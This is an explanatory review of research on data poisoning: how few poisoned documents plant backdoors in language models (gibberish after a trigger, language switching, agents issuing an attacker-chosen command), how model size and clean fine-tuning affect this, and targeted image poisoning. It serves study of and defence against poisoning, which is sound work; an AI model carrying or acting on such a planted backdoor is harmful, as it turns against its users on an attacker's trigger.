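The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a larger training set dilutes the poison in a language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), half of them on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

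The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a more than twentyfold difference that had little effect on the result.

The finding doesn't rest only on comparisons between models of different sizes. In those comparisons, larger models also had more clean data, and if they learn more from each example, that could have cancelled out the dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, with similar results. In a separate test, they fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

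The evidence comes from backdoors that trigger simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more demanding behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command the attacker had chosen. They counted an attack on a test prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

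In one study, which did a single training run per setting, a backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters worked 20% of the time when poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it worked 1.4% of the time. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues produced a reliable backdoor.

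The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the target behaviour, the poison and the later training, even if it hardly changes as the clean collection grows. Hu and colleagues kept the collection the same size, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and we can't tell from their results which one mattered.

### Why indiscriminate poisoning is different

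If a trigger phrase appears in no clean document, the model learns what should follow it only from the poisoned documents, and adding clean text doesn't contradict them. Indiscriminate poisoning, however, has to change answers on ordinary inputs, where every additional clean example trains the model towards the right answer.

In one of the earlier cases, an attacker needed 25 poisoned points per 100 clean ones to reverse the answers of the very strongly regularised classifier that averages its training examples. At that rate, the attacker needs 250 poisoned points for 1,000 clean examples and 25,000 for 100,000.

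A backdoor in a linear SVM can depend on either the number or the share of poisoned points, based on how the developer sets the regularisation parameter $C$. Suppose a trigger feature is 1 in ten poisoned points and 0 in every clean one. If we ignore the other features and the constant term, the trigger's weight is $10C$, up to a maximum of 1.

| Training examples | Trigger weight with $C=0.05$ | Trigger weight with $\lambda=0.02$ |
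|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Only the number of poisoned points matters when $C$ is fixed, but their share matters when $\lambda$ is fixed, because the penalty then grows in proportion to the data. This is also why strong regularisation could keep linear and kernel classifiers from learning a small trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest that a language model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text, which would make it more like the fixed-$C$ case.

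Damage to a language model's general ability is the closer counterpart of indiscriminate poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison. They compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed

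$$\Delta = A\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate and $A$ and $a$ are fitted constants. Each comparison used a fixed amount of training text, so here too the number of poisoned examples rose with their share.

The fitted exponent $a$ was not a whole number, which is surprising. If the loss is smooth, a small share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned points moves the weights a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the minimum, the loss grows with the square of that distance, so doubling the share should quadruple the damage.

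Halder and colleagues show that the exponent can differ when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information and the learner limits their influence. They solve a version of ridge regression in which a number $q$ describes how rare the extreme examples are. As the share of poison becomes small, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$ if the ratio of features to examples stays fixed, and $2-2/q$ if the number of examples per feature is first made very large. For $q=4$, these are 0.67 and 1.5, so reducing contamination from 1% to 0.1% cuts the damage about fivefold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. This agrees with the digit experiments, in which a few poisoned images did less harm when clean images were plentiful, although the regression model is too artificial to explain those results directly.

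### Are larger models easier to poison?

Hu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison for backdoors, because they trained all their models on the same amounts of text and poison. The table gives success rates with 0.1% poison after all stages of training, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | Trigger occurs in the user's own request | Attacker inserts a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
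| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were easier to backdoor with either trigger. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that also found larger models more susceptible.

Graf and colleagues found a different pattern when they tried to make models favour one company over a competitor. Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison raised the preference by 3 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 11 points in one with 1.3 billion. The larger model had trained on 20 times as much text, which contained 20 times as much poison. At 0.1% poison, the increase was about 19 points in both models.

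Clean fine-tuning then removed more of the effect from the larger model. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, 7 points of the effect remained in the smaller model and fewer than 3 in the larger. Hu and colleagues also put their agents through clean training, but their larger models kept more of the backdoor. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different fine-tuning data, so neither pattern can be taken as a general rule.

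For general damage, Halder and colleagues found that both $A$ and $a$ increased with model size. A larger model can therefore be damaged more than a small one at high contamination rates but less at low ones. Suppose perplexity rises by a fraction $\varepsilon$ for a small model and $2\varepsilon^{1.2}$ for a large one. At 10% contamination, the increase is 13% for the large model and 10% for the small one. At 0.1%, the large model's increase is only half the small one's.

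### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates can also hide large differences between the targeted inputs. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10. They replaced 1% of the training images with subtly altered ones, trying to make the classifier mislabel each picture as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight trials, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of them.

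Pictures that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack. The difference was largest at low doses, as the results for pictures of dogs show.

| Contamination | Success on consistently classified dogs | Success on inconsistently classified dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

Xu and colleagues also applied Lu and colleagues' threshold to networks they altered just enough to misclassify one picture. For the classes they compared, the average minimum dose was between 0.04% and 0.34%. The corresponding ten-class threshold for the badly damaged digit classifier was about 29%. The models and datasets differ, and reaching the threshold does not guarantee success, but such a large gap fits the view that clean data counteracts a change to one answer far less than changes to thousands.

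Consistent classification did not predict resistance to poisoning on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test with 0.05% poison, the attack succeeded on 66% of the most consistently classified pictures and 25% of the least consistently classified. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had not learned the dataset well, because it has only 500 training images per class, and that their behaviour during training was therefore uninformative.
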